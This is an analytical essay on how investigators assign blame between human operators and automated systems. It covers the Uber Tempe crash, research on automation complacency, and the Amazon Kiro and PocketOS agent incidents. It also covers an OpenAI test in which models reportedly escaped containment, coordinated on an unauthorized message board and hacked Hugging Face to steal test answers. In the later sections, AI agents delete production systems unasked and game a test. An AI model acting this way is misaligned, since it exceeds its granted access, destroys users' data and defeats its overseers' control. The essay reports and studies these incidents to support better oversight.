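In November 2021 Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of those who died on the Ethiopian flight, acknowledging that an unsafe condition in the plane was a proximate cause of their losses. In return, the families gave up their claims for punitive damages. That left juries to decide only how much compensation to award. One jury awarded $29 million to a UN worker's family, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. The agreement is strong evidence against Boeing, because companies rarely concede liability. But because of the agreement, no civil jury has compared Boeing's share of the fault with that of the pilots or the airline.

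The criminal case concerned deception, not the design of MCAS or the deaths. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility for their conduct and avoided prosecution under a three-year agreement.

One of the two employees was Mark Forkner, the MAX's former chief technical pilot, who had dealt with the FAA over pilot training. Prosecutors charged him with fraud but did not charge any senior executive. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat whom Boeing's engineers had kept uninformed, and a Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. The acquittal doesn't establish that the FAA had been properly informed.

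The case against the company took longer to end. On January 5, 2024, two days before the agreement was to expire, a door plug came off a 737 MAX 9 in flight, as a post by the families' lawyer recounts (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). That May, the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud program. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the plea deal in December 2024.

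In 2025 the department instead agreed not to prosecute, and Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures (Fortune, 2025). The judge dismissed the case on November 6, 2025. The families challenged the outcome, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) on March 31, 2026. In May it declined to rehear the case, according to *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026). The court held that it had no power to review whether dropping the charge was in the public interest, so its ruling did not address whether Boeing was guilty.

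In its background summary, the Fifth Circuit stated that the crashes "were caused by pilots' unfamiliarity" with Boeing's changes to MCAS. This is a poor account of the accidents, though it suits a case about information withheld from a regulator. It omits the sensor and MCAS's repeated activations, and it fits the Lion Air crash better than the Ethiopian one, which happened after Boeing had told airlines about MCAS. The judges had heard no evidence on the cause and were not asked to decide it, so the sentence is not a finding and should carry less weight than an accident investigation that examined the recorders.

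## Examining the monitoring job: the Uber crash in Tempe

Boeing expected pilots to catch a rare fault while they were busy flying. The safety driver of a self-driving test car has much less to do. The job is to watch the car drive and take over if it makes a mistake. On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down. An investigator has to ask both why she wasn't watching and whether an ordinary person could have kept watching well enough in the job Uber had designed.

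### Research on watching machines

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals on their screens. He had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report each time it jumped two steps instead of one, which happened occasionally. They missed about 15 percent of the jumps in the first half hour and more than 25 percent in each half hour after that. People who rested for half an hour between half-hour watches did not get worse.

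The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge applied such findings to industry in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). She argued that engineers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, and then ask people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. The operator has to handle the situations the engineers couldn't work out how to automate, with less practice because the machine normally does the task.

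Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely when it usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured it in 1993 by giving people two tasks to do by hand while an automated system monitored simulated engine gauges. People caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability alternated between good and poor. People who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures, so giving people other work can greatly reduce the share of failures they catch.

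More dependable automation can be harder to monitor. The psychologist Steve Casner told Scientific American that NASA researchers found this with pilots monitoring cockpit automation. A former Uber operator said in an article reposted by the AI Incident Database that it was hard "to stay 100-percent vigilant" after months in which the car had done nothing alarming.

In 2019, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined the results of 129 experiments on how long drivers need to take over from an automated car. The average was about 2.7 seconds, with averages in individual experiments ranging from under one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. Most of the experiments used an alarm to signal that the driver should take over, which makes the task easier than spotting the danger unaided.

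The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes humans as "very poor at this task". That is a sensible assumption for designing a test program, but it slightly overstates the evidence. Mackworth's participants still caught nearly three out of four signals at the end of two hours. The research shows that a person will miss some failures, but it can't show whether a particular person was trying.

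### The last six seconds

Uber had fitted its own automated driving system to a Volvo XC90. The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The road was dry and had streetlights. Herzberg was crossing about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk, and tests later found enough methamphetamine in her blood to suggest impairment.

This timeline combines the NTSB's data from the car with its analysis of the camera that faced Vasquez.

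| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not yet detected | Vasquez looked down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle, outside the car's path | The car was about 350 feet away at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, not moving | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, traveling along the next lane | The car came out of a curve, 243 feet away |
| 3.8–2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown object | |
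| 2.6 | Bicycle, not moving | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, traveling along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | It was too late to steer around her, and the software held off braking for one second |
| About 1 | | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.2 | | An alarm sounded, and the software planned to slow down gradually |
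| 0.02 | | Vasquez began steering left, at 39 mph |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors therefore detected Herzberg in good time, but the software couldn't predict where she was going. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It assumed a new object was standing still or, if it classified the object as a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that it would continue along the lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

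Uber had also limited the car's braking. When avoiding a crash required hard braking, the software waited one second, in case the danger wasn't real or the operator took over. After that, it braked as hard as Uber allowed, but only if this would prevent the crash completely. If it had recognized the danger too late to prevent a crash, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, even though braking harder would have made the crash less likely to kill someone.

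Removing the one-second wait would not have helped much by itself. Uber's software could increase its braking by only 5 meters per second squared each second. Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the speed by about ½ × 5 × 1.2², or 3.6 meters per second (8 mph). The car would have slowed from about 43 mph and hit Herzberg at roughly 35 mph instead of 39. The four seconds in which the software failed to recognize the danger mattered much more. In Uber's own simulation, a version of the software from six months later identified her 4.5 seconds before impact and avoided the crash.

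The car did not alert Vasquez to any of this until a fifth of a second before impact, when the alarm sounded. She had looked down less than half a second before the car first detected Herzberg.

### Could an attentive operator have stopped?

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The board judged that an attentive driver should have been able to notice Herzberg when the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact, because drivers in a curve tend not to look outside their lane. The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph. The board calculated that the operator had to brake within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve, or within 3.5 seconds of the car's first detection, and rounded these figures to "2 to 4 seconds".

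This calculation seems too strict. A car that brakes steadily to a stop covers half the distance it would have covered in the same time at its original speed. At the braking rate the police measured, the Uber car would have needed about 70 feet to stop, and it was that far from Herzberg a little over one second before impact. The operator therefore had closer to 2.8 seconds to react after the curve. That is about the average takeover time, but Uber required its operators to keep their hands near the wheel and a foot over the brake, which should have made them faster. Braking slightly too late to stop could also have prevented the collision by giving Herzberg time to get out of the way.

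The human factors writer Marc Green disagrees. In *Death By Uber 4*, he argues that very few people supervising a reliable self-driving car would have avoided Herzberg, even while looking at the road. She wore dark clothes, came from the side and was somewhere drivers didn't expect pedestrians. In *Death By Uber Part 2*, he also criticizes the police's visibility test. An officer driving the Volvo at 5 mph had seen a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, but the officer knew someone would be there.

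That is a good reason to ignore the 637 feet. The NTSB's conclusion requires only 243 feet, though, and its investigators visited the road at night and found the streetlights bright enough to show someone crossing. The road looks much darker in the car's video than it did to them. Green goes too far when he says that Vasquez's looking away "had no effect on the outcome". His arguments make it less certain that an attentive operator would have succeeded, but an operator who looks up one second before impact has almost no chance.

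### Uber's choices

Volvo had equipped the car with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled both whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. With Volvo's systems on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

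Volvo had an obvious interest in that result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, recreated the crash on a track with a dummy and the same model of car, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Uber's technical problem was real but solvable. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had moved its radars to another frequency and left Volvo's system on.

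Uber originally put two people in each car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. In the fall of 2017, Uber introduced a tablet that made recording easier, and it gave both jobs to the driver, which let the company run more cars. The second person had also helped watch the road and had given the driver a reason not to pick up a phone.

Vasquez looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads that night. If a second person had looked away as often, at unrelated moments, both would have been looking away about 12 percent of the time. This calculation only illustrates why a second observer can help even if neither is very good at the job. The actual figure might have differed, because the second person would have had a laptop to look at, and two people can distract each other.

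Uber already had cameras that could show whether its operators were watching the road. Supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed the recordings, and Uber said it usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, then retrained nine and fired nine. Finding that many with so few checks suggests that other violations went undetected, so Uber had reason to suspect a problem with the job and not only with those 18 operators.

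The board found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had never faced disciplinary action, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

Uber also knew about the danger of people crossing away from crosswalks. Its operators routinely encountered them, and Uber used motorized dummies to train operators for it. But its software could not assign a pedestrian outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the street. Uber therefore relied on its operators to make up for a known gap in the software, without alerting them when they were needed.

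*Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) describes blaming an inattentive driver as the standard response from Tesla and Uber. Yet after the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed a camera that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also removed the one-second braking delay and created its first safety department. These changes show which protections were practical, but they don't prove that Uber was negligent, because companies should be able to make repairs without admitting guilt.

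### What Vasquez was looking at

According to the NTSB, Vasquez was distracted by her personal phone. Video showed her putting a phone at the bottom of the center console before the drive, and streaming service records showed that her account played a television program throughout the trip. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, she looked down toward the console 23 times. Her longest look down that night lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg.

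Her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison (2022), disputed this account in *Demand For Dismissal*, a letter to prosecutors. They said that she was only listening to the show and that Uber allowed this. They wrote that her personal phone was on the passenger seat, and that the phone near her knee was her work phone, which Uber required her to monitor for a constant stream of messages on Slack, a workplace messaging service. They said the two phones could be told apart on the video by their different-colored cases.

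The letter came from defense lawyers, and it conflicts with what Vasquez had told the NTSB in an interview. She said then that her personal phone was in her purse, that her work phone was on the passenger seat and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed no such use. The streaming records show that the program was playing, but not where the phone was or whether she was watching it, and neither account was tested at trial.

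She was not watching the road in either account, but the difference matters to an investigator. If her lawyers were right, Uber had given her something else to read while she was supposed to be looking for pedestrians, and banning personal phones would not have fixed that.

### The NTSB's probable cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and inadequate measures against complacency, all resulting from an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. But in its findings, the board called Vasquez's prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

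The two statements can both be true, since a typical mistake can still cause a crash, but they point to different remedies. If distraction is typical of the job, replacing one person won't remove the danger, just as replacing the crew at Three Mile Island wouldn't have.

There is a good case for the board's ordering. Uber had put a person in the car because everyone expected the software to make mistakes. Vasquez had completed three weeks of training and knew the phone rule. If the board was right about what she was watching, she had also set up a distraction before the drive began, rather than just letting her mind wander. Research on complacency explains why an operator might feel safe doing that, but it doesn't show that she couldn't help it.

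Mackworth's participants got worse after about half an hour, but Vasquez's 26.5-second look down came only about 15 minutes after the car reached a public road, so fatigue from a long watch can't explain it. Her experience on earlier days might, because she had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode and had learned that the car could usually manage without her.

Green's best argument against the ordering is that Uber had more time and resources than Vasquez. The company had months to think about the risk, access to the research, and the power to add a second person or check the recordings, while Vasquez had a few seconds. He also objects that the board was inconsistent if it chose Vasquez because her failure came last. Herzberg's decision to cross came just as late, and so did the software's failure to recognize Herzberg. The probable cause statement doesn't mention the software's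 failure, even as a contributing factor.

Leaving the software out of the probable cause is hard to defend. Three months later, the same board included Autopilot's steering in the probable cause of the Mountain View crash, along with the driver's inattention. An expected failure can still be a cause, even if a fault in Uber's experimental system was less surprising than one in a car on sale to the public. Naming the software's failure as a cause would have made it clearer that Vasquez was the only remaining protection against it.

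Green is less persuasive when he dismisses automation complacency as a circular label that investigators infer from the crash and then use to explain it. That can happen, but Parasuraman and his colleagues measured complacency by counting missed failures in an experiment, and the Tempe investigators could measure where Vasquez looked during the whole drive. A better criticism is that the NTSB's report gives such figures only for her, although Uber had cameras in its other cars. If other experienced operators also looked away for a third of the time, the job was the main problem, but if they looked away for 5 percent, Vasquez was unusually careless.

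Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, agreed with the report but added a statement saying that Uber's managers had been complacent too. He wrote that the cars had been performing well, so the company decided it didn't need a second person. He also repeated the widespread but misleading claim that driver error accounts for more than 90 percent of crashes.

The board's recommendations show its view of the hazard better than its finding of probable cause does. It made six, to federal regulators, the state of Arizona, an association of state motor vehicle officials and Uber, and did not recommend in any of them that operators pay more attention. The finding would have matched the recommendations better if it had put Uber's reliance on a single, unchecked operator alongside Vasquez's distraction, while still recognizing that she had not done her job.

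### The prosecution

In March 2019, the county attorney of Yavapai County, who had taken over the case because of a conflict of interest in Maricopa County, found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The NTSB finished its report, which included findings on Uber's safety culture, eight months later. Those findings concerned safety and would not necessarily have supported a criminal charge.

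The case against Vasquez went back to Maricopa County, where prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. Houck's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* dates the charge to September 15, 2020, two and a half years after the crash. On July 28, 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

At the hearing, prosecutor Tiffany Brady said that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* also quotes her lawyer, Albert Morrison, who said that after Uber removed the second employee, a crash was "not a question of if but when". Brady's description was incomplete, because Uber had combined two jobs into one and Vasquez also had to note unusual events on the tablet. But she had not used the tablet in the 19 minutes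 before the crash, so that task can't explain why she was looking down at that moment.

The result resembles the experiments in which people blamed a human backup more than the machine that erred first, but it doesn't prove that prosecutors shared that bias. They had video of Vasquez looking away, while a case against Uber would have required them to connect a crime to decisions several people had made over many months. Vasquez's guilty plea is also weaker evidence than a verdict would be about who caused the death, because the plea was to endangerment rather than homicide, and a defendant may plead guilty to avoid the risk of a trial.

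Vasquez's offense was "undesignated", meaning a judge could later classify it as a felony or a misdemeanor. Riess and Sottile reported for CNN that it would become a misdemeanor only "upon successful completion of her sentence". Until then, under the Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023), it counted as a misdemeanor for most purposes but as a felony for some, such as her right to own a gun.

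Vasquez's probation should have ended in July 2026, unless the court shortened or extended it. There appears to have been no public report by early December 2026 that a judge had reclassified the offense, and only the court's docket could confirm whether her felony conviction is permanent or has been reduced. Reclassification may not be straightforward. According to the sentencing order, the rule on undesignated offenses excludes people with two or more earlier felony convictions, and LAist reports that Vasquez had two. The court nevertheless accepted a plea that left the classification open.

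### Questions about any monitoring job

An investigator can ask the same questions about a person watching a chemical plant, a warehouse robot or a set of security alerts.

1. How often does the operator have to step in? If weeks pass between real failures, assume that attention will drop, and find out what the employer did about it.
2. How long is each watch? Uber required a break only after 4.5 hours of driving, although Mackworth's participants had got worse within one hour. Check when the lapse happened too, because a long shift doesn't excuse a mistake made in its first few minutes.
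3. How much time did the operator have between the first visible sign of trouble and the last moment when action would have worked? Compare this with the response times of ordinary operators, including slow ones, and not just with the average.
4. Did the machine signal that it was uncertain? Uber's software changed its classification of Herzberg repeatedly without alerting Vasquez. Too many alerts would have caused problems of their own, so ask whether the company tested any.
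5. What else did the employer want the operator to look at or do? Include messages, forms and tablets, and check whether the operator was using them at the time.
6. Did the employer measure how well people were watching? Ask for recordings of other operators on the same task, preferably chosen at random. These are the best evidence of whether a lapse was normal.
7. What would have prevented the harm if the operator had missed the failure? List every other safeguard, who removed it and why.
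8. Did the operator do something that most colleagues would not have done, even in the same badly designed job? Answer this after the others, because the recordings and the employer's rules may change what looks unusual.

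## Examining the approval job: people who supervise AI systems

Unlike Vasquez, many people who supervise AI systems don't have to watch them continuously. The system produces a diagnosis, a loan decision or a command for a server, and a person approves, corrects or rejects it. If the result does harm, the logs record that somebody clicked "approve", which looks like agreement to everything that followed. Whether that person really agreed depends on what they could see, how long they had to decide and whether they could have refused.

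### How approving differs from watching

An approver usually has an advantage over a safety driver because the machine waits for an answer, but the approver may have to give hundreds of answers a day. If a company has a reviewer approve 600 AI decisions in an eight-hour shift, the reviewer has 48 seconds for each, without breaks. If a proper check takes four minutes, the reviewer can check 120 decisions and has to take the other 480 more or less on trust. A finding that the reviewer "failed to check" one of those 480 would be accurate, but staffing would have caused the missed check.

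Reviewers may also lack information. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes checking single outputs from overseeing a system over time. A radiologist can correct an AI-written report on one patient, but somebody has to follow many patients' results to notice that the system is getting less accurate. A bank employee who sees one loan application at a time can't tell that the AI rejects more applicants from one neighborhood.

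Even with enough time and information, a reviewer may accept an automated recommendation without enough independent checking, a tendency called automation bias. It overlaps with complacency, but it can also affect attentive reviewers, because reading the machine's answer first may change what they look for.

People who distrust an automated system don't always check its work. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* cites a survey of 1,100 software developers in which 96 percent said they did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48 percent said they always checked it before adding it to a project. The company behind the survey sells a code-checking tool, so it had an interest in finding that developers don't check enough.

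### How often reviewers catch wrong output

The clearest experiments come from medicine. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they look. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The researchers made the suggestion wrong for 12 of the 40 test images.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
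|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time after a bad suggestion. An investigator who applied the substitution test to one of these mistakes would have to conclude that most colleagues would have made it too. A real system should be wrong much less than 30 percent of the time, so people would expect fewer mistakes, which could make them harder to catch.

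Training in how to use AI may not solve the problem. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. All of them could consult advice from ChatGPT and were free to ignore it, but for half of them the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group's diagnostic scores averaged 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the other group. The scores measure the quality of the physicians' reasoning and don't show how many of the errors they noticed.

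Adding a person also does not always improve an AI system's results. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did better, on average, than people without it, but worse than the better of the two alone. An employer that presents a human reviewer as a safeguard should therefore have evidence that its own reviewers improve results.

An approval rate alone is poor evidence of how carefully someone reviews. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of its permission requests. They may have been careless, or most of the requests may have been fine. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 items and 20 are wrong. A perfect reviewer rejects those 20. Another reviewer rejects 20 items at random and catches, on average, fewer than one of the mistakes. Both approve 98 percent of the items. To tell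 them apart, an employer could occasionally plant errors, as the medical researchers did, and count how many each reviewer catches.

### Amazon and the meaning of "user error"

In December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool that customers of Amazon's cloud business use to track their spending, went down for 13 hours in part of China. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarizes a Financial Times report in which four people familiar with the matter said Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

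Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It told the Financial Times that by default Kiro requests authorization before taking any action, but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

That explanation leaves out most of what an investigator would want to know. As TechTarget notes, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. Amazon described Kiro's default setting but didn't say whether Kiro asked for approval that day, what the engineer saw, or who the "user" was. If somebody else had set up the role and the engineer didn't know how much it allowed, the engineer didn't make the error.

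In the original Financial Times report, *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), the employees said that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which such changes normally require. Amazon had also set a target for 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding every week. After the outage, it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. A second approver might have stopped the change whether a person or an agent had proposed it.

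Amazon's best argument is that the same thing could have happened with any tool, or by hand. This is true in that the permissions would have let any tool or person delete the environment. Gizmodo answers that a person could have made the same error but didn't. Investigators could usefully apply the substitution test to the agent by giving several engineers the same task and permissions and seeing how many would delete the environment. If hardly any would, Kiro's behavior was part of the cause, along with the permissions.

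The company's statements about a second incident are also easy to misread. Amazon told the Financial Times that "both instances" were user error and that the second had not affected a customer-facing cloud service. In its public statement, it called the claim that a second event had affected the cloud business "entirely false". Both statements can be true if there was a second incident that customers didn't notice, but someone who read only the public one might think there was no second incident.

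A similar argument followed in March 2026 over outages on Amazon's shopping site. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), an internal briefing note listed new uses of generative AI, without fully established safeguards, as a contributing factor. Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval rules and said only one of the incidents had involved AI. In that incident, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon called this user error and described the cause as "unrelated to AI".

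By Amazon's own description, though, a person acted on a machine's wrong recommendation, as the radiologists did. The person might have been careless, or the tool might have presented old information without showing how old it was. Amazon did accept some responsibility, saying its systems had allowed the mistake to have a broader impact than it should have.

### The PocketOS deletion

Sometimes the person blamed never had anything to approve. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, on April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was part of the coding tool Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a hosting company, stored the database.

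PocketOS's founder, Crane, blamed Cursor and Railway in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He says the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It found an access token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume in nine seconds. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and no confirmation prompt appeared.

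Many people online blamed Crane instead. *C'est entièrement la faute de ce type* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") (Baba Aissa, 2026) describes the argument that followed his post. Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), confirms much of Crane's story but differs on the token. Both companies had reputations to protect, so the points they agree on are the most reliable.

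| What made the loss possible | Who controlled it | What the accounts agree or disagree on |
|---|---|---|
| A powerful token sat in a file the agent could read | PocketOS | Crane says he thought it was only for managing web domains |
| The token gave access to the whole account | PocketOS created it using Railway's software | Railway says narrower tokens existed but its design didn't make the choice obvious; Crane says every token had full power |
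| Only written instructions stood between the agent and a destructive command | Cursor and PocketOS | Crane says both had rules in place; Railway doesn't dispute this |
| Deletion through Railway's programming interface was immediate | Railway | Both agree; deletion through the website allowed 48 hours to undo it |
| PocketOS's latest usable backup elsewhere was three months old | PocketOS and Railway | Crane says Railway kept backups in the same volume; Railway says it also had disaster backups offsite |

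Crane was responsible for some of this, because a company whose customers can't operate without its data should keep a recent copy with another provider. His responsibility for the token is less clear. Abdelwahab says Railway's narrower tokens covered less of an account, but he doesn't say they allowed fewer kinds of action, so a token limited to PocketOS's live environment might still have been able to delete the live database.

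Railway later recovered the data and made deletions through its programming interface reversible for 48 hours. That change would have protected Crane even if he had made every mistake his critics accused him of.

Crane's strongest-looking evidence is the agent's "confession", a message in which it listed the rules it had broken and stated that it had guessed instead of checking. Investigators should treat this message cautiously, because a language model writes such an explanation after the event, in answer to a question, and it may not match the process that produced the command. The parts that other records can confirm are more useful. For example, one of the rules that the agent quoted prohibited destructive *git* commands, which change a project's saved code, but the deletion was a different kind of command. The failure may therefore have involved a gap in the rule as well as an agent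 that didn't follow the rule's intent.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws when the models broke out of the test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. In July 2026, people argued over whether to describe the incident as the act of an AI or a human failure. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards of the model it was testing. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called the incident the first real-world case of people losing control of an AI.

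Several security specialists blamed the people who had set up the test. The models had escaped through a previously unknown flaw in software for installing packages. According to *Помилка OpenAI призвела до злому Hugging Face на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, specialists expect software to have flaws and questioned why OpenAI had connected that software to the test at all. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) calls the incident a classic failure of isolation, because every agent could reach a shared component with network access.

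An outside investigation by two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, added evidence about what OpenAI could have noticed. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, say that about 1,200 agents worked together on an unauthorized message board and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI missed several chances to spot this, starting in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses both the models' misalignment (their pursuit of aims their developers didn't intend) and how much the company's safeguards covered.

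Both descriptions are right, since the models carried out the attack and people built the environment that failed to contain them. "Human error" also means something different here than it did at Amazon. Nobody was approving the agents' actions one at a time. The critics blamed people who had chosen the safeguards and whose company had weeks to act on a warning, so this isn't a moral crumple zone. It could become one if OpenAI blamed the team that saw the message board in May. An investigator would first need to know what that team understood, whom it told and whether it could stop the tests.

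### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires makers to help overseers stay aware of it. When a system identifies someone at a distance, such as by their face, two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

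Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. They must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. These duties fall on the organization, not the individual overseer. An employer that assigned 600 decisions a shift to someone with no power to reject them would have trouble showing that it had met these duties.

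The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Investigators should check the amended law for the date that applied on the day of an incident. The coding agents at Amazon and PocketOS probably wouldn't count as high-risk anyway, so for them the Act is more useful as a standard for comparison than as a rule somebody broke.

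Qazi's trial suggests that making reviewers aware of automation bias may not protect them from it, which is a reason to doubt one part of Article 14.

### For and against requiring a human

Critics argue that when the law requires a person to oversee an AI system, that person can end up taking the blame for its failures. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight in 2022. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms while shifting responsibility to frontline staff. Gaube and colleagues, who support human oversight, warn that badly designed oversight gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

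Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that many AI safety methods leave users and frontline developers to notice and control risks that come from the design of the whole system. They support this with past disasters and do not measure who gets blamed for AI failures, so the paper is more useful as a warning than as an estimate of how often this happens.

But removing the human can leave nobody to answer for the harm. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane blamed two companies and many commenters blamed him, while his customers tried to work out who had reserved their cars. A named person with real authority gives the people affected someone to ask, and has a personal reason to object to a dangerous setup before it goes into use.

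In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that manages a research leader's email and handles dozens of messages an hour. If she had to approve each reply, there would be little point in having the agent. They propose that she set its limits beforehand, including when it must stop and ask her, then inspect the results and revise the limits. She would have to answer for what the agent did even if she wasn't at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions.

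Answering for something in this sense means explaining and justifying it to the people affected, which is different from deserving punishment. It seems reasonable to ask this of the research leader, or of Crane, who could decide what his agent had access to. It would be unfair to ask it of an employee who only clicks "approve" under rules somebody else wrote. Baum and colleagues' argument therefore supports naming an overseer, but that person should be whoever sets the permissions, often a manager.

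### Records to collect

A few records that Amazon hasn't included in its statements could settle much of the dispute. The same records are worth requesting in any case where a person approved an AI system's work or supposedly could have stopped it.

| Record | What to look for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts shown | The exact wording and screen, what information was missing, and whether the system asked at all | A product's default settings don't prove what appeared that day |
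| Permissions granted | Who granted them, when and for what task, and what else they allowed | The operator may not have known how broad they were |
| Approval rates | This reviewer's rate compared with colleagues' rates, and how many planted errors each caught | A high rate is normal if the system is usually right |
| Time per decision | The time from display to click, the number of items waiting, and how long a proper check takes | A quick click may follow a careful check on another screen |
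| Authority to stop the system | The written policy, earlier refusals and what happened to the people who refused | An employee may have the authority on paper but get in trouble for using it |

Investigators should ask for the logs first. Article 26 requires organizations to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but an inquiry may begin after that, and a company using an ordinary coding agent may delete its logs sooner.

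## Examining routine workarounds: the nurse and the dispensing cabinet

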